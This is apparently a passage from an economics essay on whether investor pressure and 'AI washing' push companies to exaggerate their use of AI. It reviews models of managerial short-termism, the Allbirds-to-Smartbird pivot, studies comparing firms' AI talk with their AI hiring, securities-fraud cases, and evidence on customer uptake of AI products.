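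With these numbers, both outcomes are possible whenever *q* is between 0.71 and 1.41. The range widens to 0.64 to 1.59 if the manager cares 50% more about the share price, and disappears if she doesn't care about it at all. If *q* is above 1.41, she will pursue growth whatever investors expect, and she is right to. A young AI company with a huge untapped market may be in that position, so heavy spending to win customers does not by itself show that investors have distorted its choices.

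Aghion and Stein then let *q* change over time. Selling hard uses up waiting customers, and working on margins lets demand build up again. In their simulation, new demand arrives at a constant rate:

next period's *q* = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × *e*) × *q* + 0.2

A manager who ignored the share price would put 22% of her effort into growth and hold *q* at 1 indefinitely. A manager with *α* = 1 cannot keep *q* there. The model assumes that investors expect last period's strategy to continue for as long as it can, so she works on margins until *q* passes 1.41, then puts all her effort into growth. After two periods, *q* falls to about 0.58. She then returns to margins for nine periods, and the cycle repeats without any panic or any change outside the company.

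New demand for any product eventually declines, and as it does, the best policy is to shift effort gradually from growth to margins. A manager who watches her company's share price pursues growth for too long and then cuts costs too abruptly. In one simulation, she returns to growth once more before abandoning it permanently.

This gets worse when investors are less careful and look only at the figure that matters most to them. The range in which both outcomes are possible then grows from 0.71–1.41 to 0.65–1.55, because a manager who changes course gets no credit for the improvement. Aghion and Stein also suggest, without a formal model, that investors may judge a whole category of companies by the same figure. If investors had judged every internet retailer by its growth because growth suited Amazon, smaller shops would have had to pursue growth too. The same could happen to AI companies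 with very different prospects.

Aghion and Stein argue that a manager couldn't escape the trap by announcing a change of strategy. Investors couldn't trust her, because a manager who expected a lucky year for sales would announce a growth strategy to get the credit. They acknowledge a larger weakness in their model, which is that a company may pursue growth early to lock in customers and cut costs later because that is the best plan. Amazon's change of course fits both explanations equally well.

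Aghion and Stein propose separating the two by measuring how strongly share prices in an industry respond to sales growth and to margins. They predict that companies will push sales harder when share prices respond more to growth, and that this link will be strongest where managers can sell their shares soon. Private companies would serve as a comparison. In 2008 they knew of no study that had done this.

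### Inflating figures that investors already distrust

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that managers may distort their results even when they fool nobody. In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by neglecting customer service. Investors can't see her do this, but they know that managers do it.

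Suppose a company would naturally earn $100 million and investors assume that every manager inflates earnings by $5 million. A manager who does so reports $105 million, and investors correctly deduct $5 million. An honest manager reports $100 million, and investors wrongly assume the company would naturally have earned $95 million. Everyone would be better off if all managers stopped, but if investors trusted the figures, each manager would gain by inflating hers.

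The model also gives the size of the damage. Let *r* be the return investors require, *f* the fraction of her shares the manager sells this year, and *w* the weight investors give to current profit when they forecast later profits. She goes on borrowing from next year until the last dollar costs her:

(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *f*) × (1 + *f* × *w* ÷ *r*)

If *r* is 10%, *f* is 10% and *w* is 0.2, this comes to $1.47, compared with $1.10 for a manager who sells no shares. A manager who sells a tenth of her shares would therefore turn down a hidden investment that would return 40% in a year.

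A manager may put investors first to protect the company rather than out of greed. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, considers managers who fear that a poor year will lower the share price and let a raider buy the company for less than it is worth. They raise current profit to prevent this, but doing so harms the company's future.

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives the usual reply that even shareholders who will sell next week gain from a good long-term investment, because the share price rises as soon as the market learns of it. That argument holds for investments everyone can see, such as a new factory. Stein's model concerns spending that investors can't distinguish from waste, and it predicts that managers will cut that spending first.

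*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2017) finds that about 4,000 listed US companies between 1983 and 2010 had profits just above analysts' forecasts far more often than just below. Research spending grew about 2.6 percentage points less in companies that narrowly met the forecast than in those that narrowly missed it, a gap equal to about a third of average growth. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no such gap. Chief executives whose companies narrowly missed the forecast received about 7% less pay.

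The estimate for research is imprecise, and companies chose their own group, so the gap doesn't measure a forecast's effect on an otherwise identical company. One explanation for the lack of a gap in equipment spending is that accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years, so cutting it does little for this year's profit. Still, research growth rebounded within two years, which looks more like managers postponing projects to meet a target than abandoning bad ones.

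Young AI companies face little of this pressure, because investors can infer almost nothing about their future profits from their current ones. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But the same logic applies to whichever figure investors use instead. If they judge a company by its run rate, it could offer customers discounts to bring orders forward into the month it will report. Once investors suspect this, they will mark down every company's run rate, which penalizes those that don't offer such discounts. If this is happening, outsiders should see sales rise before funding rounds and fall afterwards.

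### When investors are wrong

In Stein's models, the share price is right on average. Catering theory instead assumes that investors sometimes overpay for a fashionable quality and that managers then supply it. Baker and Wurgler use "catering" for any action meant to push a share price above the company's lasting value.

Baker and Wurgler suggest that the conglomerates of the 1960s, which bought up unrelated businesses, may have been catering to investors. Shares in thirteen leading conglomerates returned 385% between July 1965 and June 1968, against 34% for a broad index of industrial companies. Conglomerate mergers peaked in 1968. Over the next two years the same shares lost 68%, and companies later spent decades selling off the businesses they had bought. The timing fits this explanation, but they admit that nobody has tested it systematically.

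Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, model how much a manager would overinvest to benefit current shareholders. If investors overvalue whatever a company builds by 20%, and the error fades at the same rate as current shareholders sell, those shareholders collect on average an extra 10% on each dollar of real value. A manager acting for them will keep investing until the last dollar she spends creates only 91 cents of value. If the shareholders never planned to sell, she would stop when the last dollar created a full dollar of value.

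To test this, Polk and Sapienza studied US listed companies between 1963 and 2000. To identify overpriced ones, they measured the part of reported profit that was not backed by cash and was unusual for that company. Earlier research had found that shares in companies with a lot of such profit later do badly. A typical increase in this measure went with extra investment worth about 2% of a company's capital, or 7% of the average company's investment. The result was slightly weaker but still held among companies that sold no new shares, so those companies were not simply spending money raised by selling shares at an inflated price.

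Other results also fit the theory. The link was about twice as strong in companies that spent heavily on research, which investors find hard to value, and about 50% stronger in companies whose shares changed hands often. Companies that invested unusually heavily also later earned low returns for their shareholders.

This is the best evidence for any of these mechanisms, but it concerns company spending on buildings and equipment and doesn't directly show which products companies design. Polk and Sapienza concede that no test of mispricing can be conclusive, because low later returns might reflect lower risk. Baker and Wurgler add that nobody has established how large the effect is across the economy.

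A harder problem is that managers may be just as optimistic as their investors. In *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Investment*, Alti and Tetlock model how overconfidence and a habit of projecting trends too far distort expectations of a company's productivity. Fitted to company data, the model closely matches both share returns and investment without assuming that any manager sets out to exploit investors. An AI executive who spends too much on data centres could therefore be acting in good faith.

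Managers' decisions about shares can help show whether they believe their own story or are catering to investors. Managers who believe it think their shares are too cheap, so they should avoid issuing new ones and hold on to those they have. Managers who are catering know the shares are too expensive and should be glad to sell. The test is less reliable for AI companies, because even managers who believe their story may need to sell shares to pay for computers.

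Catering also predicts that AI spending should rise if investors start paying more for companies that invest in AI than for similar companies that don't, and fall again when that premium disappears, even if customer demand doesn't change. Studies of share prices can show whether investors pay such a premium for AI talk.

### What venture funds want from the next round

These models describe managers of listed companies. In a start-up, the venture funds on the board often have as much influence as the founder, and they have incentives of their own. A typical fund charges its investors, such as pension funds and universities, about 2% a year of the money they have committed and keeps about 20% of the profits. It usually has around ten years to return the money, so it must sell its shares at some point, whether or not the start-up has become profitable.

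Until then, the fund generally values its holding at the price other investors paid in the latest round. If it pays $20 million for a tenth of a start-up and the next round values the whole company at $1 billion, the fund can report a holding worth about $100 million, minus dilution from the new shares. Venture investors call this a markup. It brings in no cash, and the fund normally collects its share of the profit only when it sells. But a fivefold gain helps the partners raise their next fund. If they raise $1 billion, the 2% fee brings them $20 million a year, even if the start-up later fails.

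In Pluralistic, Doctorow accuses Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, of abusing this system. He describes Son declaring that a start-up like the office-rental company WeWork was worth $1 billion, investing a tiny fraction of that sum, and presenting the figure as a market price. WeWork is a poor example because other investors had valued it at well over $1 billion before SoftBank first bought shares in 2017, and SoftBank put in billions of dollars and lost most of them. The case does show that a price is weak evidence when the same investor keeps setting it, and that a markup is worth little to a fund that can't sell.

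Valuations can mislead even when an outsider sets them. New investors in a start-up usually get the right to take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, the company is valued at $1 billion. If the company later sells for $500 million, a tenth of the proceeds would be $50 million, but the fund can take back its $100 million instead. The fund is willing to pay more because of this protection, but the $1 billion valuation is calculated as if every share had it.

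Funds also have an honest reason to steer companies towards growth. Most start-ups return little, so a fund depends on one or two very large successes. Suppose a founder can build either a modest business certain to be worth $50 million, or one with a 2% chance of being worth $10 billion. The gamble is worth $200 million on average, and a fund with thirty companies will want her to take it. She has only one company and might reasonably prefer the $50 million. If she takes the gamble, customers who would have been happy with the modest product may lose it.

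In his interview with Salon, Doctorow says that AI's backers don't need the technology to do what its sellers promise, provided they sell their stakes before customers ask for refunds or the company runs out of money. The backers have a reason to care how many customers keep paying full price, and what each costs to serve, if the buyers of those stakes ask about it. Their interests differ from the customers' when buyers look only at how fast sales are growing, or also expect to sell quickly.

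If venture-backed AI companies make product decisions to raise their valuation in the next funding round, they should charge less and give away more than self-funded companies that sell similar tools, especially in the months before they raise money. Some of that gap would appear anyway, because a company with more cash can afford to wait longer for a profit. But it would be harder to explain a burst of discounts that ends soon after each round that way, since the company would then have even more cash.

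## Do investors reward an AI label with little behind it?

Managers gain from putting a fashionable label on a business only if investors will pay more for its shares because of the label. Economists test this by measuring a share's abnormal return, which is its return minus what the market's movement would predict. A name change is a good test because it costs almost nothing and leaves the company's products, staff and customers unchanged.

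### Adding and dropping ".com"

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that took internet-style names during the dot-com boom. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% in the ten days around the name change announcement. The gain was similar whatever the company's involvement with the internet. This is hard to explain as a response to business news, because a name change would have revealed more about a company first moving online than about one that already sold everything there.

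The shares did not drift back down after the announcement, so Cooper and colleagues called the increase in value permanent. But they measured prices during a boom, before investors' enthusiasm for internet shares had been tested. In *Name Changes*, Rau summarises a follow-up paper on the period after internet shares crashed in mid-2000. Few companies were still adding ".com" to their names, and many were removing it. Those that removed it earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement.

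Some of that 64% may have been recovery, since a share that has just crashed can rebound within sixty days. Companies active enough to change their names may also have had other good news. Still, if the dot-com name had been valuable in itself, dropping it should have cost shareholders money.

Mutual funds show the same pattern. Rau and two co-authors found that funds tend to change their names to match whichever investment style has recently done well. In the year after the change, the renamed funds took in about 30% more money than expected, although their performance did not improve.

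### Allbirds becomes Smartbird

Allbirds made wool trainers that were popular in Silicon Valley, and investors once valued it at more than $4 billion. At the start of April 2026, it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April, it announced that it would rename itself NewBird AI and use $50 million of new funding to buy AI chips and rent them out. Its shares rose more than 700% during the day (Roytburg, *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*, 2026) and closed up 582% (Bloomberg Law, *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It*, 2026).

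Allbirds was worth about $22 million before the announcement, according to Whalesbook's *Allbirds Pivots to AI, Stock Surges 300% Amid Dilution Fears*. A 582% rise takes that to about $150 million, and the share price from roughly $2.50 to $17. The new funding can't account for the difference, because it was a $50 million convertible loan, which adds as much debt as cash.

By June the company had changed its name again, to Smartbird, and appointed a new chief executive. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also doubled its financing to $100 million but had no customers or data centres. Smartbird's report for the quarter to 30 June, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that lenders had provided only $8.25 million of the $100 million and could choose whether to provide the rest. Revenue for the quarter was $2.76 million and the cost of earning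 it was the same, which left nothing to pay overheads of $10.7 million.

The share price later lost nearly all of its gain. Stock Analysis' *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)* shows a closing price of $2.77 in late August, about 10% above its price before the announcement and 84% below the close on 15 April.

The company nevertheless kept the money it raised from the spike. Between April and June it sold about 2.59 million new shares for $15.4 million after costs, or roughly $6 each. That was about 70% of the company's total market value in early April. At August's price the same shares were worth $7.2 million, so buyers who held on to them had lost more than half their money. In June the company also raised the limit on these share sales by $48.1 million, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Smartbird Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

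In the spring, the company warned of substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. In August it said the doubt had lifted. Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt* quotes its reasons, which include the share sales, the sale of the shoe business, the loan and cost cuts. A company that sells shares while they are overpriced, even for a few weeks, can therefore stay in business for much longer.

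Smartbird did not have to lie to investors for this to happen. It tells them that the AI business is "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven" and that its share price "may not reflect the fundamental value or prospects" of that business. The company may still build something customers want, but investors paid for the plan before there was anything to judge it by.

Allbirds made headlines because a 582% rise is so rare. Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company, also made headlines in 2017, when its shares closed up more than 180% after it announced a move into blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Roytburg notes that the exchange delisted the company within months. Such cases show what can happen when investors are excited, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary company gains by talking about AI.

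### What ordinary companies gain from talking about AI

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or its investment in AI. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, looked for it in 721 listed US companies from 2016 to mid-2024, using 20,135 quarterly company observations. Li left out the information and technology industries, so the results apply to companies that use AI in some other business, and not directly to companies that sell it, such as OpenAI or Nvidia.

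Li compares what the companies said, or "talk", with what they did, or "walk". Talk comes from the prepared remarks that executives read out on quarterly calls with investors. For each year, Li had a program find the 100 terms that executives used in the most similar way to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms, and Li kept only those in which the company claimed to be investing in AI at the time, using its own staff. The score is:

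talk = sum of (each term's similarity to "AI" × number of uses) ÷ total words × 100

Suppose an executive speaks 5,000 words, including five such terms, each with a similarity of 0.6. The score is 5 × 0.6 ÷ 5,000 × 100, or 0.06, which is about one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average. Fewer than one observation in twenty scored that high, and at least three-quarters scored zero.

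Walk comes from employees' online résumés:

walk = positions whose descriptions mention AI ÷ all positions with descriptions × 100

The average share of AI positions was 0.39%. To check whether these positions reflected real work on AI, Li looked at patents. Companies with more AI staff than usual later filed more AI patents, while companies that talked about AI more than usual filed slightly fewer.

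#### Whether hiring follows the talk

Companies that talked more about AI had more AI staff over the following two years. But large, rich companies tend to both talk more about AI and have more AI staff, so this doesn't show that any company acted on what it said. To account for this, Li compared each company with itself at other times. A company that talked about AI more than usual was no more likely to have extra AI staff at any point in the next eight quarters.

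This is the main evidence that much AI talk is empty, but there are two reasons for caution. Li kept only talk about current investment, so a company that hired a team in January and truthfully described its work in April would show no further rise in hiring after the talk. The share of AI staff also changes very little within most companies. Fixed differences between companies, together with the other controls, explain about 93% of the variation, which leaves little for talk to predict.

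Li also reports that talk about AI predicted hiring before 2019 but not afterwards, which would suggest that claims became less reliable as AI became more fashionable. The evidence for the earlier period is limited, though, because the method looks back eight quarters and the data start in 2016, so "before 2019" can mean little more than 2018.

#### How large the reward is

In the three days around an earnings announcement, one standard deviation more talk was associated with an abnormal return of about 0.25 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 0.4. Li's text gives the unit as basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, but it must be percentage points. In the same table, an earnings surprise of typical size moves the share price by about 1.0, which is plausible as one percent but absurdly small as a hundredth of one percent.

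A quarter-percent gain adds $12.5 million to the value of a $5 billion company. That is tiny next to the dot-com gains, and investors would hardly notice it among a share's ordinary price movements. But the executive only had to add a few sentences to a speech. If her own shares gain $1 million for each 1% rise in the price, those sentences make her about $250,000 richer for as long as the gain lasts.

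To see whether it lasts, Li looks separately at companies that talked about AI but had no AI-related positions in any of the following four quarters. The table shows the abnormal return, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk. Each figure for companies without AI staff is the sum of two of Li's estimates.

| Period | Companies with some AI staff | Companies with none |
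| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days around the announcement | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| 180 days after | +0.87 | −0.01 |
| 270 days after | +1.47 | −0.57 |
| 360 days after | +1.39 | −1.16 |

The two groups differ clearly only at 270 and 360 days. In the first three days, the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether empty talkers received the full quarter of a point or nothing. The later gap depends on Li's controls, such as company size and research spending. At 360 days, it is 2.6 points with the controls and 0.75 without them, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

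The timing is also a problem, because Li identifies empty talkers by what they did in the year after they spoke and measures their share price over much of the same year. If a company's sales collapse during that year, it will probably cancel its plans to hire AI staff, and its shares will fall too. Investors would then seem to have punished it for empty talk when they were reacting to the sales.

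The results for real investment need similar care. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with returns about 25 points higher after 360 days. But that increase adds about 1.2 percentage points to the share of AI positions, which is three times the average share, and few companies change that much. The hiring also may not explain the higher returns, because companies that are doing well for other reasons can afford to hire more people.

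#### Who does the talking

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a much better subject for impressing investors, and Li used it to study executives' motives. Li ranked companies by how much the chief executive's wealth rises when the share price goes up by 1%, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. After the release, the top fifth increased their AI talk by 0.88 standard deviations more than the bottom fifth. Their AI staff grew by only 0.04 standard deviations more, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups had not been diverging in the year before the release.

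This is what Stein's model of short-sighted managers, which Li uses to frame the study, would predict. But the measure is in dollars, so it tends to be highest for the founders and long-serving heads of large, successful companies. Those companies may have had more to say about ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to their executives' shares. Li controls for company size, which deals with part of the problem. Hiring also takes longer than talking, and the data end about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, so they may miss later hiring.

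### The same pattern in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, did a similar study of about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using more than 45,000 quarterly observations from 2018 to mid-2025. They too left out software and computing firms, as well as banks and other financial companies.

Their measure of talk includes pictures. They count AI terms in company reports, then have an AI model that can read images compare the charts and slides with the text around them. A diagram of a working system with test results gets an exaggeration score near 0, and a stock picture beside grand claims gets a score near 1. They combine the two as follows:

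talk = density of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration score)

The model's scores agreed well with those that people gave to a sample of 500 documents.

As in Li's study, companies that talked more about AI also invested more in it, but the link disappeared when Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time. Among companies that struggled to raise money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. Those companies have the least money to spend on AI and stand to gain the most from impressing investors.

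Both the early reward and the later penalty were larger than in the United States, although the two studies measure talk differently, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. A one-standard-deviation increase in talk was associated with an abnormal return of about 1.2 percentage points in the seven days around an earnings announcement. For companies that talked a lot and invested little, the same increase was associated with a 180-day return 7.4 points lower than for other companies. Wen and Guo identify these companies by what they invest over the following year, so their study has the same timing problem as Li's.

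The study is weaker than Li's in some ways. Its measure of real investment combines the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. A carmaker that hired a hundred battery engineers would score well on this measure without doing anything in AI. Wen and Guo also report that 12.4% of their observations show AI washing, which they define as talk in the top 30% of an industry followed by investment in the bottom half. But if talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations would meet that definition by chance. The 12.4% figure follows from their cutoffs and does not show how common exaggeration is. They compare it with a US figure of 10.8% that they attribute to Li, whose paper does not contain it.

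Wen and Guo also found that the companies they class as AI washers had written about blockchain and the metaverse more than others in their industries between 2017 and 2021, and they found no sign that these companies had followed through. This suggests that some managers habitually adopt whatever investors are excited about. The finding supports Lopatto's complaint that the industry jumped from NFTs to the metaverse to AI only indirectly, because it concerns companies outside the technology industry and Lopatto's argument is about those inside it.

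*Speculation in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper presented at an accounting conference, ranks companies by how much they talk about AI on earnings calls and by their real AI effort. It reports that for about three quarters investors overvalued the companies with the largest gap between the two ranks, and that prices corrected over the next seven quarters.

In all the studies, a company's talk about AI is a poor guide to what it will do next. Investors pay slightly more for the shares of companies that talk about AI, but companies with nothing behind their talk lose that gain later. The timing of the loss differs: it appears within six months in China, after about nine months in Li's data, and over nearly two years after the third quarter in the conference paper. The shared findings are still some evidence, because the researchers measured both talk and action in different ways.

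### Start-ups and the AI label

Start-ups have no daily share price, so researchers look at how much money these companies raise. The best-known figures come from *The State of AI* (2019), by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. It reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. It also found that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more in their funding rounds than other software companies.

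Many of the 40% had never called themselves AI companies. Websites that track start-ups had put them in the category, and a founder has little reason to correct a flattering mistake. MMC's figures therefore don't show that two-fifths of AI start-ups were lying to get more money, though people often put the two findings together and conclude this.

The funding gap also comes from comparing AI start-ups with other software companies. Isolating the label's effect requires comparing two similar start-ups with nothing special in their products, only one of which carries the AI label. A company that trains models to design drugs needs more money than one that makes a payroll app, and its backers would give it more even without the label. Raising more money also doesn't mean getting better terms. A founder who raises 30% more by selling 30% more of the company gets no premium. At least one study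 from 2026 finds no funding premium for the label.

The gap is therefore weak evidence that the label alone attracted money, and the evidence is also old. Using AI might have made a start-up impressive to an investor in 2019, but AI companies now receive more than four-fifths of US venture capital, and the label can't distinguish start-ups when nearly all of them carry it.

### When exaggeration becomes fraud

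US law has no separate offence of AI washing. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, rely on general rules against fraud in the sale of shares, which apply to private start-ups as well as listed companies. To prove a violation of the main rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that a statement was false or misleading, that it would matter to a reasonable investor, and that the person who made it knew it was false or was reckless about it. For some other charges, the SEC has to show only carelessness.

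Courts usually don't hold companies liable for vague boasts, on the theory that no sensible investor relies on them. A company is therefore fairly safe saying "We are a leader in AI", but it risks liability if it says "our AI handles nine orders in ten" when the true figure is one in ten.

The shopping app Nate is an example of how hidden clerical work can make an AI business look more profitable than it is. Nate raised more than $42 million by telling investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping site. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. According to the indictment, the AI completed effectively none of the purchases, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors would still have to prove these allegations. Nate had run out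 of money in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing.

Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising technology company Kubient, pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. Kubient had an AI tool that was supposed to detect fake traffic on advertisements. It reported $1.3 million in revenue from testing the tool for customers, though it had not done the work, and used that figure when it went public.

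The SEC's own cases have ended more mildly. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. They had broken rules against misleading clients. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through restaurant orders, had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on most orders. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor financial condition.

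Builder.ai, a London company that Microsoft had backed, sold a service that was meant to use AI to build apps for customers with little technical knowledge. When it collapsed in May 2025, it became a well-known example of fake AI, and a story spread widely that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Former employees told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the software industry, that the story was wrong. They said the company had openly employed many developers to build customers' apps, while a separate team worked on real AI tools.

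The more serious problem was in Builder.ai's accounts. The company had cut its 2024 sales figure from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender then seized most of its cash, and US prosecutors reportedly asked for its records. Companies can inflate their sales without AI too, but an exciting AI story may make investors less likely to ask how sales grew so fast.

The Kubient and Builder.ai cases suggest that investors who want to avoid fraud should spend less time checking whether the AI is real and more time verifying the customers. Calling Kubient's supposed customers could have revealed more than examining its software.

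### Who catches the exaggeration

Specialist investors seem to be the first to notice when an AI label has little behind it. Li identified 98 funds that invest in AI companies and checked which shares they held. Slightly more of these funds held shares in companies that talked more about AI, but the effect disappeared if the company had no AI staff. AI staff had more than five times the effect of talk. Ordinary funds distinguished less clearly between companies that had AI staff behind their talk and those that didn't.

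Wen and Guo found that large investors in China who hold shares for long periods, such as social security funds, reduced their holdings in companies that talked a lot but invested little, while large short-term investors bought more. They attribute the difference to visits to companies' premises, but their results tables include no test of this. In *Speculation in the Age of AI*, the later price correction was larger where institutions owned less of the company, which suggests that mispricing is greater when fewer professionals are watching.

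Prices take most of a year to adjust even if specialists can see through empty talk. A fund that doubts a company's claims can avoid its shares, but that doesn't affect what enthusiasts will pay. To push the price down, the fund would have to borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Anyone who had done that with Allbirds early on 15 April could have lost several times their stake by the end of the day, despite being right about the business.

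Journalists are often quicker than the authorities. The Information reported on Nate's use of human workers in 2022. Prosecutors charged its founder about three years later, when the money was already gone. Prosecution may deter other founders, but it does little for people who have already invested.

Most of what Li measures would never reach a court, because an executive who talks about AI five times in a speech and then hires nobody has probably not said anything false. Only investors can penalise her, and if Li's estimates are right, the penalty takes about nine months to appear. Executives who sell some of their shares before then keep the early gain on those shares, as Smartbird kept the $15.4 million it raised while its share price was high.

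## Do customers get value from AI products?

Investors pay slightly more for shares of companies that talk about AI, but customers often pay less for products labeled as AI. Some of the evidence comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for games, gadgets and other projects. These backers get the product but no shares, so they resemble customers more than investors. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to state on their project pages whether and how they had used AI.

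Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They classed about 15% as AI-related because the title or description contained an AI term. They then calculated:

effect of the rule = change among AI projects − change among other projects

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all projects equally, such as a weak economy. By this measure, the rule led AI projects to raise 39.8% less money and attract 23.9% fewer backers. The estimates imply that AI projects raised about 25% more than similar projects before the rule and about 25% less after it.

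Some of that fall may have another cause. Only about 1,200 of the 20,514 projects that ended after the rule carried an AI notice. If 15% of the 20,514 were AI-related (roughly 3,000), most of the AI-related projects used in the estimate may have shown backers no notice. Image and text generators were also improving quickly, which may have increased the number of hasty projects.

Wang and Liang also ran four small experiments in which 318 people read altered versions of real notices. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pledge averaged 1.9 when AI had done most of the work and 4.6 when it had played a small part. Readers also thought the creator was less competent when AI had done most of the work. Willingness to pledge averaged 3.2 for a gushing notice and 4.6 for a restrained one, and the gushing notice made readers suspect AI washing.

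These experiments compare different notices, so they don't measure the effect of having a notice at all. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested that in 2024 by showing people otherwise identical descriptions of products such as televisions, with or without the words "artificial intelligence". The words lowered people's stated intention to buy, especially for riskier purchases. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual purchases, but the effect was in the same direction as Kickstarter's.

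Investors and customers can disagree about a product and both be right. A games publisher that replaces its illustrators with AI may become more profitable, which pleases shareholders, while players think the art is worse. Still, if the AI label attracts investors but puts off customers, a company has a reason to use it mainly with investors, which fits the labelling claim. People who avoid AI-made art may also use a chatbot every day, so their dislike of the label doesn't show whether AI products are useful to them.

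### How many people use AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. Estimates of use at work vary widely because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau counts workplaces; its figures appear in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) count workers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the consultancy McKinsey asks people, most of them managers, about their organisations.

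| Survey | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | US workplaces that use AI | 25% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers who use it for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in some part of its business | nearly 90% |

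A café with four staff counts as much in the Census figure as an office with 4,000. McKinsey's sample leans towards large organisations, with more than a third of its respondents working for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. All the figures are consistent with most large organisations having tried AI and a minority of workers using it often. Regular use is growing, however. In Gallup's surveys, daily use rose from 10% of employees in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 16% a year later.

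Free use is weak evidence of value because it shows only that the product is worth the user's time. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot and someone who would stop using it if it cost a dollar each count as one weekly user. In early 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Free users can also switch to a rival easily. CTV News cites US media reports that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had first expected, partly because of competition.

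Use at work has a different weakness as evidence of value, because an employer may have required it. The software company Shopify made AI use "a baseline expectation" for all staff, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. Teams had to show why AI could not do a job before they could ask to hire someone. Under such a rule, employees have good reason to use AI whether or not it helps. The rule does show that managers, who have to pay for the tools, expect a benefit, but they may be guessing.

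Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it several times a week. Gallup treats that support as a cause of use, but use may also lead to support, because managers have more reason to support a tool that already works well for their team.

### What customers will pay for

Renewals at full price would be the best evidence here too, but AI companies publish them much less often than subscriber numbers.

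Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for its office programs, at a list price of about $30 per person per month. It had 15 million paid seats in January 2026, among 450 million business subscribers, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). By July it had more than 30 million, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. That is fast growth, but 30 million seats is still only about 7% of the January subscriber base.

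The number of paid seats also doesn't measure how many people use Copilot or how many customers chose to buy it separately. An employer that pays for 10,000 seats may have 3,000 people who open the assistant. Microsoft's finance chief credited revenue growth partly to a new, more expensive bundle called E7, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*. A customer who buys a bundle for its security features may get the assistant along with them. The doubling therefore shows that more employers are willing to pay for packages that include Copilot, and the first renewals will be better evidence of whether they value Copilot itself.

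Coding tools provide clearer evidence because many charge by use and customers can stop at any time. In McKinsey's survey, about 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The organisations reporting the largest gains from AI were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents (programs that write and change code with little supervision) because of cost. These organisations could drop the tools if they got nothing from them, but they seem to want to use them more than their budgets allow.

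Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents also said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the product or feature itself with coding agents. The survey does not show how well the in-house versions work or what they cost to maintain.

#### Value that customers do not pay for

Economists measure how much customers gain from a product by consumer surplus, the most they would pay for it minus what they do pay. If a subscriber would pay up to $50 a month and the price is $20, her surplus is $30. A free user who would pay up to $5 has a surplus of $5, which no company records as revenue.

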